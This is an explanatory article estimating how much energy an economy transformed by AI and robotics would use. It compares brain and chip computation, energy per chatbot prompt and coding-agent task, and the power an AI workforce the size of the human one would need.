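# Energy demand of an economy transformed by advanced AI and robotics

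## How much energy does the world use now, and what would AI and robots change?

The energy demand of an economy transformed by AI and robotics is the energy the world would use if machines did much of the thinking and manual labour that people do today. No such economy exists, so every figure for it is an estimate based on present-day numbers. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, now use about 2% of the world's electricity. How far demand could rise depends on how many machine workers there are, how much power each one draws, how much energy building them takes, and whether the economy changes size.

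### Units

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A 2,000-watt kettle turns 2,000 joules of electricity into heat every second. In three minutes it uses 360,000 joules, or 0.1 kilowatt-hours. World energy statistics use exajoules (EJ, a million million million joules) or, for electricity, terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand million kilowatt-hours). Dividing a yearly total by the length of a year gives average power. A convenient unit for power at world scale is the terawatt (TW), which is a million million watts. A thousand terawatts make a petawatt. One terawatt sustained for a year is 31.5 EJ, or 8,760 TWh.

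Primary energy is the energy in fuels and natural flows, before losses in power plants and engines. A coal power station burns coal holding roughly 0.3 kilowatt-hours of energy to deliver the 0.1 kilowatt-hours that heat the water in a kettle. Across all fossil fuels, about two-thirds of the energy is lost during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

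This makes comparisons between electricity and primary energy easy to get wrong. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the yearly data book of the energy industry's professional body, counts nuclear power by the heat that reactors produce, but hydro, wind and most solar power by the electricity they generate. Nuclear plants generated 2,845 TWh in 2025 and appear in the primary total as 31 EJ. Hydroelectric dams generated 4,479 TWh, over 50% more, but appear as only 16 EJ. The same data centre therefore adds three times as much to world primary energy if it runs on nuclear power rather than hydropower. The difference is partly physical, since the reactor does release the extra heat.

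Operating energy is what a machine uses while it runs, and embodied energy is what it took to make the machine. For a car, the petrol it burns is operating energy, and the energy used to smelt its steel and mould its tyres is embodied energy. For AI, embodied energy covers chip factories, steel, concrete and cooling equipment. Kolasi, in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, estimates that AI accounts for up to 1.1% of world energy demand in 2026 when the whole supply chain is included, while Our World in Data reached 0.2% from electricity alone. Part of that gap comes from Kolasi's broader definition of AI, which includes self-driving vehicles, industrial robots and a good deal of business software. Kolasi also describes the analysis as a first-order approximation. The 1.1% is best read as an upper figure, though counting the supply chain surely raises AI's share.

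### The starting figures

The Energy Institute puts world energy use in 2025 at 600 EJ. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data, puts it at 655 EJ, as reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from firewood and other solid biomass, which the Energy Institute leaves out because it counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables. A round figure of 20 TW, or 630 EJ a year, lies between the two. The 9% difference between the estimates is small compared with the uncertainties about AI.

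Electricity totals also depend on what is counted. Power stations generated 32,202 TWh in 2025 by the Energy Institute's count, while the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives consumption as 28,600 TWh. The Energy Institute's figure is gross output, which includes the electricity that power stations use themselves and the electricity lost in the grid.

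Estimates for data centres differ much more. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025. The Energy Institute reports a figure of 788 TWh from the data company S&P Global, which is 62% higher. S&P's analysts start from a database of individual data centres and make assumptions about how hard and how long each one runs. Those assumptions are the more likely reason for the higher total, since covering only 47 countries and leaving out small server rooms should lower it. Both figures include ordinary web hosting, storage and business computing as well as AI.

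The Energy Institute's total equals 73 gigajoules (billion joules) of primary energy a year for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. The figure is 270 gigajoules per person in the United States and 14 in Africa. The world's labour force is roughly 3.7 billion people. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day turns them into heat at a rate of 97 watts, which is why 100 watts is the usual round figure for a human body at or near rest. The brain uses about a fifth of that, or 20 watts.

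Converted to average power, the starting figures look like this:

| Quantity | Energy per year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| World primary energy, rounded | 630 EJ | 20 TW |
| World electricity generation (Energy Institute) | 32,202 TWh | 3.7 TW |
| Data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 485 TWh | 0.055 TW |
| Data centres, 2025 (S&P, in the Energy Institute review) | 788 TWh | 0.090 TW |
| Bodies of the world's 3.7 billion workers | 12 EJ | 0.37 TW |
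| Brains of the same workers | 2.3 EJ | 0.074 TW |
| Primary energy per person, world average | 73 gigajoules | 2,300 watts |

The average person therefore uses about 23 times as much power as their own body, nearly all of it through existing machines. The world's data centres already draw about as much power as the brains of its entire workforce, but this comparison doesn't measure how much thinking each does per watt.

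### The IEA baseline

The IEA projects that data-centre electricity use will roughly double from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, growing 14% a year and reaching about 3% of world electricity demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that the power use of AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period. The energy used per AI task is falling fast, but total use is rising because more people use AI and energy-hungry uses such as AI agents are spreading.

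The new projection is close to the 945 TWh in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, published in 2025. That report also included three alternatives to its base case, Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, to account for uncertainty about AI uptake, hardware and software improvements, and energy supply bottlenecks. *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030*, published by Invezz, cites the report's base-case figure of about 1,200 TWh in 2035, with the warning that uncertainty widens after 2030. This figure implies growth of under 5% a year between 2030 and 2035.

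At 1,200 TWh a year, data centres would draw 0.14 TW on average. That would be a serious matter for grid planners where data centres cluster, but it is small for the world as a whole. Data centres also contributed little to recent growth in electricity demand. World demand rose by about 800 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Data centres, which used 415 TWh in 2024 by the IEA figure in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, accounted for about 70 TWh of that rise, or 9%.

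### Adding up a transformed economy

For an economy in which machines do much of the work, the sum has four terms, each an average power:

$$P_{total} = N_{AI}\,p_{AI} + N_{R}\,p_{R} + P_{build} + P_{people}$$

$N_{AI}$ is the number of AI workers and $p_{AI}$ is the power each one draws, including cooling. One AI worker is enough computing to supply one workday-equivalent per day, which is the output of a person in an eight-hour day. A computer that works at human speed and draws 1,000 watts around the clock does three workdays in every 24 hours, so it counts as three AI workers at 333 watts each. $N_R$ and $p_R$ are the same quantities for robots. If the computer that controls a robot is in a data centre, its electricity is counted under either AI or robots, but not both.

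For a machine workforce of 3.7 billion, each kilowatt of power per worker would require 3.7 TW, equal to all the electricity the world generates now. In primary energy, that would be 3.7 TW if it came from solar panels, as the Energy Institute counts them, and about 11 TW if it came from reactors.

$P_{build}$ is the energy to build and maintain the machines. If each machine has embodied energy $e$, a fraction $\delta$ of the fleet of $N$ machines wears out each year, and the fleet grows at a continuous rate $g$, then

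$$P_{build} = N\,e\,(g + \delta)$$

Suppose a fifth of the machines in a fleet wear out each year. Keeping the fleet at a constant size then takes a fifth of its embodied energy annually. A fleet that doubles every year also has to add machines at a continuous rate of 69% a year, so it needs 89% of its embodied energy annually, about four and a half times as much as a constant fleet of the same size. Embodied energy can therefore be a small share of energy use in a steady economy but the largest share in a fast-growing one.

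$P_{people}$ is the power that people would continue to use, and it starts near 20 TW at today's scale of output. A worker who loses a job to a machine still eats, heats a home and travels. Blast furnaces and lorries use the same amount of fuel whoever operates them. Automation would end some commuting and office heating. The term could also shrink for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a switch to electric cars. In a foreword to the Energy Institute review, the think tank Ember says an electric car needs less than a third as much energy as a petrol or diesel one.

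### Ways of estimating it

Extrapolating a trend is the quickest method. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, start with AI at 1.5% of world electricity in 2024, let it grow by 15% a year, and find that it matches all other electricity use by about 2050. The 1.5% is the IEA's share for all data centres, so Netflix counts as AI. The date is also hard to reproduce. AI has to make up a ratio of 98.5 to 1.5, and at continuous growth rates of 15% for AI and 2.9% for everything else (the recent rate for electricity that the authors cite) the time needed is

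$$t = \frac{\ln(98.5/1.5)}{0.15 - 0.029} \approx 35 \text{ years}$$

which gives 2059. A date near 2050 requires the rest of demand to stop growing altogether. And if data centres instead kept to the pace of under 5% a year that the IEA's older base case implies for the early 2030s, the crossing would lie roughly two centuries away. A trend carries no information about what the computers are doing or when the work runs out, and a trend in data centres has no robots in it at all.

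Counting workers is a bottom-up method. It multiplies the number of jobs of each kind by the power a machine needs to do one, then adds the results. This ties energy use to the work done, and anyone can check each input. But it tends to miss that people buy more of something when its price falls. If an AI lawyer costs a hundredth as much as a human one, people have no reason to stop at today's amount of legal work. These counts also leave out $P_{build}$ unless someone adds it separately.

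The remaining method is to model a growing economy in which machines produce goods, including more machines, and energy use follows from the growth. Only this kind of model can represent industry that reproduces itself. However, its results depend on quantities nobody has observed, such as how long a robot-run factory would take to make its own replacement. It can also leave out the hardest part of the problem if it assumes that energy supply grows as freely as everything else.

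### Three meanings of "transformed"

Estimates often disagree because their authors have different economies in mind. Three cases cover most of the range.

In the half-cognitive case, AI does half of the world's cognitive work and people do everything else. The number of AI workers is then half the labour force, 1.85 billion, reduced by the share of the world's work that is manual. Robots add very little to the total, and $P_{people}$ does not change.

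In the full-automation case, AI and robots do all the work, and output stays at today's level. Computers and robots together do the work of 3.7 billion people. The fleet is already complete, so $P_{build}$ covers only replacement machines. The case is artificial because an economy with that much cheap labour would probably grow, but it separates the energy needed to replace people from the energy needed for growth.

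In the doubling case the automated economy keeps doubling, so its energy demand has to be described by a growth rate and a level at a given date. History gives a loose guide to how much energy that growth would need. Over the past 75 years world energy demand grew six-fold while the economy grew 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute, so each doubling of output took about 20 years and came with roughly 60% more energy. If that ratio held, one more doubling would take the world from 20 TW to 32 TW, and ten would take it past 2,000 TW. If energy grew in proportion to output, ten doublings would take it to about 20,000 TW. The historical ratio comes from an economy run by people to meet their own needs. An automated economy that puts most of its output into new machines, mines and power plants could easily need more energy per unit of output.

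## Does a brain or a chip use less energy for the same work?

There are two ways to estimate $p_{AI}$, the power that one AI worker draws. One is to work out how much computing a brain does and then look up how much power a chip needs to do the same amount. The other is to pick a task, such as answering a question or fixing a bug, and compare the electricity an AI system uses to do it with the energy a person uses.

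For the same amount of computation, a chip probably uses at least 20 times as much energy as a brain, though the uncertainty is so wide that it could use less. If we compare tasks instead, a chatbot's short answer takes about as much energy as a brain uses in a minute, while a coding agent can use more energy working on one bug than a programmer's body uses in a working day.

### How much computing does a brain do?

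In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the answer.

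The mechanistic method estimates the brain's computation from the signals that neurons pass to each other across junctions called synapses. It multiplies the number of synapses by how often a signal crosses each one and by the number of operations needed to model a crossing. The physicist Max Tegmark assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, firing about once a second, and gets 10¹⁵ operations per second. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible using this method.

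The functional method starts with the computation needed for a job that a part of the brain does and a computer can already do, then scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, which gave him 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this approach less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

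The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The communication method, which Carlsmith covers only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

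Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

Saying that an amount of computation is enough to do a brain's work is a weaker claim than saying it is equivalent to the brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can estimate how many bricks would build a bridge across the same river, but the steel bridge doesn't contain any particular number of them. The method that needs the least computation for a task may also be nothing like the brain's. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person, using a minute fraction of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

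Other objections would raise the estimate. Brains also signal through diffusing chemicals, electric fields and perhaps the glial cells that surround neurons, and a few estimates that try to include these reach 10²¹ FLOP/s. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. This makes it hard to be confident in estimates for the human brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons. FLOP/s also leave out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does.

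### Watts per brain's worth of computing

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow, assumes a server with eight accelerators that delivers about 30 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws about 12 kW. If we take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as equivalent to one brain anyway, the server uses about 400 W per brain equivalent, or 20 times the brain's 20 W.

Counting the brain's energy use outside working hours cuts the ratio of server to brain energy from 20 to about 4.6. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, but the brain draws 20 W through all of them, so it uses 88 watt-hours (Wh) per hour of work. A server can run other jobs when the working day ends, so it still uses 400 Wh per hour of work.

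Newer chips narrow the gap further. The specifications for NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, a server with eight Rubin accelerators, list 140 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at about 24 kW, or 171 W per brain's worth of computation.

These are peak rates, though, and chips rarely reach them when they generate text. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle while it does. Servers reduce this idle time by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that one reading of the weights serves all of them.

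For a realistic figure, suppose the server achieves 30% of its peak arithmetic. This is an assumption, and a fairly generous one for generating text. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, take busy servers to draw about 70% of their maximum power, and let cooling and other overheads add between 5% and 40%. With 20% for overheads, a brain's worth of computing on a Rubin server takes

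$$\frac{171 \times 0.7 \times 1.2}{0.3} \approx 480 \text{ W}$$

At a realistic 10% of peak, the newest hardware would take 1,440 W, slightly more than the older server's theoretical figure.

We can check the 480 W figure against a working model. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, uses 0.39 Wh to read 500 tokens and write about 300 on servers with H100 chips, which date from 2022. A model of this type does roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴ operations in total. That works out to about 2,200 W for a brain's worth of computation, so 480 W is the right order of magnitude for a chip several years newer, though possibly a bit low.

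Chips use energy very inefficiently when they process requests one at a time instead of in batches. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights this way on a server with two accelerators. It produced 48 tokens a second while drawing about 1,400 W. By the same rule of two operations per weight, a brain's worth of computing would take over 500 kW.

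The power needed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre of 40,000 Rubin chips, a brain's worth of computation takes 625 W with 16-bit numbers, 143 W with 8-bit numbers and 71 W with 4-bit numbers, with the chips running at peak speed. Nothing about a brain determines which precision to use for the comparison.

All of this matters less than the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match a brain. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, the 480 W falls to 5 W, well below what a brain uses. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the figure rises to 48 kW.

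### Energy per prompt and per task

Measuring energy per task avoids having to convert the brain's work into FLOP/s. For short chatbot exchanges, most recent estimates are similar. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt across the computers that run its Gemini chatbot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining what that figure covers. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft modelled a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models, including the whole server and cooling.

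All three figures come from companies that sell AI, but independent measurements of open models on well-batched servers are similar or lower, partly because most count only the accelerators' energy use. Much higher earlier figures, such as 2.9 Wh in 2023, assumed servers without batching.

The median prompt's energy use is a poor guide to the total, because a few long answers use a large share of it. In the Microsoft model, a billion queries a day use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each on average, more than twice the median. Spare capacity and networking account for part of the difference. Queries where the language model reasons at length before answering, with about 5,000 tokens of output, use a median of 3.91 Wh.

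Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results, use far more energy. Luo and colleagues ran an agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and measured the power drawn by the whole server. Each task took 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), enough to run the server for about 35 minutes at its average power. A problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, took 87 Wh when the model reasoned at length. Neither figure includes data-centre cooling.

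Both figures would be lower in a commercial service. The coding agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server when it answered many chat requests at once. Dividing 830 Wh by 63 gives 13 Wh, which is too low because part of the gap comes from pauses while the agent runs tests and from the growing record of its work it must process at every step. The same model in a busy data centre would probably use between 13 and 830 Wh per bug, and a larger model would use more.

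Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, estimated the electricity used by his own AI work in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, or 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh a day. The token counts come from complete logs, but the energy per token is an estimate because Anthropic doesn't publish that figure, and the total could be anywhere from 70 to 330 kWh.

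Hausfather's median session used 600 Wh, while another user, Simon Couch, estimated 41 Wh for his own. Most of the gap comes from the number of tokens, about ten million in Hausfather's session and 592,000 in Couch's. Both work out at 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens. His sessions were lighter, but *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Willison, 2026) reports Couch's estimate that a day of heavy use takes as much energy as 4,400 typical chatbot queries.

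In Hausfather's logs, 96% of those tokens were text that the system had already processed and stored and was now rereading, and only 0.4% were new output. The pattern is common. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, whose median request carries 68,000 tokens of context, about 93% of it already stored, and produces 247 tokens. Rereading stored text uses much less energy than processing new text, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less, which is a large part of Hausfather's uncertainty.

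Energy per token can also be misleading. Running a model with less precise numbers usually saves energy on each token, but *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that agents run this way sometimes need so many extra tokens that they use up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. Failures also raise the energy used per completed task, so an agent that fixes half the bugs it attempts uses twice as much energy per fixed bug as per attempt.

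### What to count for the machine

The narrowest measure counts only the energy used by the chips. Luo and colleagues found that the accelerators used only 55–59% of the server's power. The rest went to ordinary processors, memory, fans and losses in power conversion. On that measure, the 830 Wh bug would have used about 460 Wh. Adding 20% to the server's 830 Wh for a data centre's cooling and other overheads would bring the total to 1,000 Wh.

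Then there is training, which happens once and serves every later use. If training takes energy $E_{train}$ and the model answers $N$ prompts before its developer retires it, the full energy per prompt is

$$e_{full} = e_{use} + \frac{E_{train}}{N}$$

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, says the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At 270 gigajoules per American, that is about 300 gigawatt-hours. This adds 0.8 watt-hours to each prompt if spread over a billion prompts a day for a year, or 30 watt-hours if spread over ten billion prompts in total.

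Final runs also made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development at the three companies for which Epoch has estimates. If xAI's proportions are similar, including the rest of development raises the 0.8 Wh to more than 3 Wh, several times the energy of answering an ordinary prompt. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of development, is lower, at 0.6 Wh, probably because free chatbots do less computing per answer and their development energy is divided among a great many users.

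### What to count for the person

A brain uses 20 W and can't work without a body, which uses about 100 W. The body needs food, and farms, fertiliser plants, lorries, fridges and cookers use energy to supply it. If they use five joules for every joule that people eat, feeding one person takes 500 W. The five is illustrative, but the true figure can't be far higher, because five already puts the world's food supply at 4 TW, a fifth of all primary energy. A person's whole way of life takes 2,300 W on average worldwide and about 8,600 W for an American.

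Dividing the energy an AI uses for a task by these numbers gives the break-even time. A person who finishes the task faster than that uses less energy than the AI.

| AI task | Energy | Brain only (20 W) | Body (100 W) | Food supply (500 W) | Way of life (2,300 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Long reasoning query (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.91 Wh | 12 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 28 seconds | 6 seconds |
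| AIME problem, no batching (Luo and colleagues) | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours | 52 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Claude Code prompt (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Software bug, no batching (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | 42 hours | 8.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 22 minutes |

The AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A contestant's body uses 20 Wh per problem, far less than the unbatched server. But if the model's 10,500 tokens took as little energy each as the same server achieved with batching, they would use only 2.7 Wh, less than the 4 Wh that the contestant's brain uses. Long chains of reasoning don't batch as well as short chats, so the true figure is higher. Still, whether the machine uses less energy for mathematics seems to depend more on how many people share the server than on the chip.

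If a programmer needs an hour to fix the bug, the agent uses about 40 times as much energy as the programmer's brain and eight times as much as the body, but only about a third as much as the average person's way of life uses in that hour. The last two columns also compare primary energy for the person with electricity for the machine. If the electricity comes from coal, the machine's energy should be about three times higher and the break-even times three times longer.

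A comparison that counts the energy used to train a model should also count the energy used to raise a person. The average person uses 20,000 kWh a year for all purposes, or 10 kWh per working hour if they work 2,000 hours. Including 20 years of growing up before 40 years of work raises that to 15 kWh per working hour. However, a developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, while every new worker has to grow up and go to school.

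The claim that AI writes or draws with less energy than a person depends on this whole-life accounting. If a page of text takes a writer an hour, the writer's share of world energy use in that hour is 2,300 Wh, more than 7,000 times the roughly 0.3 Wh for a chatbot. For an American writer, the ratio is nearly 28,000. The comparison is even less favorable to an illustrator who spends an afternoon on a picture, because the method assigns energy to people in proportion to the time they take.

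When a chatbot does an hour of a writer's work, the writer still lives and consumes energy during that hour, so nearly all of the 2,300 Wh is used anyway, and the chatbot uses another 0.3 Wh. In a comparison of total energy use, a person's consumption would count only if giving the work to a machine meant that there were fewer people or that they consumed less.

The machine can save only the energy that the work itself required. Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 W, so an hour of typing uses about 50 Wh, and a writer who gets the page from a chatbot and shuts the laptop saves energy. But an agent that uses 830 Wh to spare a programmer an hour at the same laptop uses more energy than it saves. Savings from commuting and office heating could change that result, but only if people stop travelling and the offices close.

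The whole-life comparison is useful for deciding how to get more work done. Adding an average person to the workforce adds 2,300 W of consumption, or more if that person supports children, while a machine worker adds only the power it draws.

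## How much power would an AI workforce as large as the human one need?

With present technology, enough AI to do the work of the world's 3.7 billion workers would probably need between 0.1 and 2 TW of electricity. The bottom of that range is about twice what data centres use now, and the top is more than half of all the electricity the world generates. The range is wide mainly because there is very little evidence on how much computing a day's work takes.

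Energy per workday-equivalent makes the estimates easy to compare. If a person works 250 days a year and an AI system uses $e$ kilowatt-hours for each workday, replacing $N$ people takes an average power of

$$P = \frac{N \times 250 \times e}{8{,}760 \text{ hours}}$$

Each kilowatt-hour of computing needed to do one person's work for a day adds 0.106 TW to the power needed to match a workforce of 3.7 billion people. This workforce includes manual workers, because a robot that does their jobs needs computing as well as a body.

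### Counting tokens

A model of AI energy demand from 2026 starts with the tokens used in a day's work and follows the money from there to electricity. Its central inputs are 12 million tokens per workday-equivalent and a price of $1.40 per million tokens, which makes $16.80. The company that runs the AI spends 60% of that on delivering the service, 12% of the delivery cost goes on electricity, and electricity costs $0.06 per kWh:

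$$e = \frac{12 \times \$1.40 \times 0.60 \times 0.12}{\$0.06} \approx 20 \text{ kWh}$$

A billion AI workers would therefore use about 5,000 TWh a year, or 15% of the world's electricity. The model's rounded results are 2,000 TWh a year for an AI workforce 10% the size of the human one, 20,000 TWh for one of equal size, and 100,000 TWh for one five times as large. These equal an average power of 0.23, 2.3 and 11 TW. Without the rounding, a workforce of 3.7 billion would need 2.1 TW.

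The author originally assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. With the other inputs unchanged, that gives 840 kWh per workday and 89 TW for the whole workforce, more than four times the world's primary energy use. After publication, a reader pointed out that SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, had published examples of its own staff's AI spending. Work that would have taken an analyst eight hours used very roughly $7 to $30 of tokens from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, or 7 to 30 million tokens at about a dollar per million. The author then lowered the inputs to around 10 million tokens and $1 per million (the averages in the final version are slightly higher), which reduced the energy estimate by a factor of 42.

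A few examples from one firm could change the answer this much because there was so little other evidence. The original inputs should also have looked suspicious. They imply $700 of tokens a day, and few employers would replace a person who earns $240 for eight hours at $30 an hour with AI that costs nearly three times as much.

The new figure of 12 million is not very solid either. The author draws token use from a PERT distribution, a curve defined by a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, with an average of

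$$\frac{\text{minimum} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{maximum}}{6}$$

The maximum is 70 million tokens, and its one-sixth weight in the formula adds 11.7 million to the central estimate. Nearly all of that estimate therefore comes from a guess about the most demanding work. The formula also sets the most likely value at 200,000 tokens, below the minimum of 500,000, which looks like a mistake. Changing it to 2 million would raise the central estimate only to 13 million.

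There is a bigger problem with the conversion from money to energy. The model's inputs imply 1.7 kWh per million tokens, about 25 times the 60 to 70 Wh that Hausfather and Couch each estimated for their own use of Claude Code. The uncertainty in Hausfather's estimate is far too small to explain the gap.

Part of the gap comes from the electricity price. One basis for the 12% share is a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power, which is about 15 cents per kWh at full load. The model instead divides by a price of 6 cents, which overstates the energy two- to threefold. The 60% delivery share may also be too high. It comes from the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed its costs were only 15.5% of its theoretical revenue. Changing both inputs lowers the model's estimate to about 0.2 kWh per million tokens,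 roughly three times the direct estimates.

If a workday takes 12 million tokens at 65 Wh per million, it uses 0.8 kWh, and the whole AI workforce would need only 0.08 TW.

### Counting operations

The other approach starts from the brain's computing power instead of tokens and prices. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. A person works about 23% of the hours in a year, so matching one worker takes an average of 0.23 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On the server described in the previous section, this needs about 90 W around the clock, or 3.2 kWh per workday. For 3.7 billion workers, the total is 0.34 TW.

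This is less than a sixth of what the token model gives, even though the operations method assumes more computation. Matching a brain for eight hours takes 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Epoch AI estimates that producing a token with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, takes 100 to 600 billion operations. At that rate, 12 million tokens would take at most 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, a quarter of the brain figure. The real number is much lower because most of an agent's tokens are stored text that it rereads.

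The two methods therefore differ in their energy per operation. The token model probably overstates it, for the reasons above. The operations method certainly understates it, because it assumes that chips run at peak speed and leaves out cooling. With the previous section's more realistic assumptions, including 30% of peak speed, the 90 W becomes about 260 W and the workforce needs 0.95 TW. At 10% of peak speed, the workforce needs 2.8 TW, which is more than the token model's estimate.

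Operations are also a poor guide to how much agent work a chip can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak arithmetic speed with 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold. Agents need a lot of fast memory to hold their stored text, and newer chips have improved more in memory than in arithmetic. But Li's figures are estimates of what the hardware should be able to do, and a test with the model Kimi K3 reached only about half the calculated speed, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

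### How many workers can existing chips support?

Estimates for real fleets of chips are another check on these numbers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match by dividing the tokens OpenAI could produce in a day by the tokens in a human workday. OpenAI's computing capacity for running models was equal to about 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The number of ChatGPT messages suggested about 20 trillion, and the combined estimate was 19 trillion.

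Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a human workday in two ways. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5, so Epoch AI also used software tasks from METR, which compares AI systems with people by how long the tasks take a person. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

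Epoch AI didn't convert its estimate to energy, but there are two ways to do so. The first uses the power needs of the world's AI chips, which are equivalent to 15 million H100s and need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 670 W per H100-equivalent, or 0.32 gigawatts for the 480,000 that ran OpenAI's models. The second uses OpenAI's data-centre capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, as Epoch AI reports elsewhere. OpenAI used about 44% of its computing to run models, which makes 0.84 gigawatts. Dividing the two results by 7 million workers gives 46 to 119 W per worker, or 1.1 to 2.9 kWh per workday. Across the estimate's whole confidence interval, the figure could be from 0.03 to 50 kWh.

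The same hardware would support only about 100,000 brains' worth of computation running around the clock, 70 times fewer than 7 million. This suggests that current AI needs far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the tasks it can do. The comparison is weak evidence about tasks AI can't do yet, which may well need more computation.

Newer estimates also depend heavily on the choice of model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated how many agents could run at once on the chips that memory makers can supply from 2025 through 2027. They estimated 33 to 171 million for the most capable models, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Since agents can run 168 hours a week, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many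 hours as 8 billion people, more than twice the human workforce.

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures how many coding agents a system can run while keeping each one fast enough. In NVIDIA's results with DeepSeek V4 Pro, its GB300 system ran 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 16 W per agent, and the older H200 ran 2,600, or 385 W per agent. An eight-hour session would use 0.13 kWh on the GB300 and 3.1 kWh on the H200. NVIDIA sells both systems and has an interest in the comparison. The GB300 figure also implies only about 940 W per chip, so it probably excludes cooling and perhaps other equipment.

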